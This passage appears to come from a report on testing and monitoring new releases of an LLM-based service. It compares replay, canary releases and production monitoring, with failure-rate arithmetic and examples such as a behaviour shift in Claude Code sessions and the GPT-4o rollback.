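**Replay** sends logged requests to the old and new builds and compares the replies. Of the three methods, it fits most easily into a release gate, because the team can run it before any user is exposed to the new build and can use paired statistics. A random sample of last month's requests comes much closer to meeting the condition behind the 3/n bound than fuzzed prompts do. The sample also provides realistic seed prompts for a fuzzer and the weights for correcting the fuzzer's results.

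Replay is less reliable across a whole conversation. If the new build responds with "Which lamp do you mean?" where the old one looked up the order, the customer's recorded next message no longer fits. Replay therefore works best one turn at a time, with the earlier conversation held fixed. The shop must also connect the test to simulated tools, or a replayed request may refund the same lamp twice. Privacy rules limit which messages the shop can keep, and Zhao warns that records of use are incomplete. Past requests also don't cover the uses a new feature will attract. Jones and colleagues suggest adding small beta tests, but point out that attackers may adapt to the model once it is public.

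**A canary release** exposes the new build to new uses and to customers' reactions. If the shop's host sends 1% of a million daily requests to the new build, a day without failures gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, provided that something detects every failure. Customer complaints are a poor way to detect them. Suppose the new build gives a bad reply to 1% of requests and one affected customer in 50 complains. The canary then produces two complaints a day, which are easily mistaken for the usual ones, while a full release produces 200. The team should assign whole customers to the canary and compare results by customer, because problems can cluster, as the misrouted requests did in 2025. It also has to run the canary long enough for slow faults to appear, since a one-hour trial could not have exposed a bug that begins after an hour of inactivity.

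Production monitoring covers the whole service and continues between releases. This matters for faults such as the routing error, which became much worse after a change elsewhere. A team can send known prompts to the live endpoint at regular intervals, so they go through the same routing as customers' requests. It can also run exact checks on traces. If each trace recorded the type of server that handled the request, a rule could flag a short request on a server meant for long ones without judging the reply.

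Changes in behaviour can also be a warning. InfoQ reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the assistant had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Engineers can measure this shift without judging whether any particular edit was good. It can't show that quality has fallen, since a better model might need less research, but it gives them a reason to investigate.

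Monitoring prevents more harm when the team can act quickly. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday night after the release, which reduced much of the problem, but the full rollback that began on Monday took about 24 hours. For a service with a million daily requests and a 1% failure rate, a day's delay means another 10,000 bad replies.
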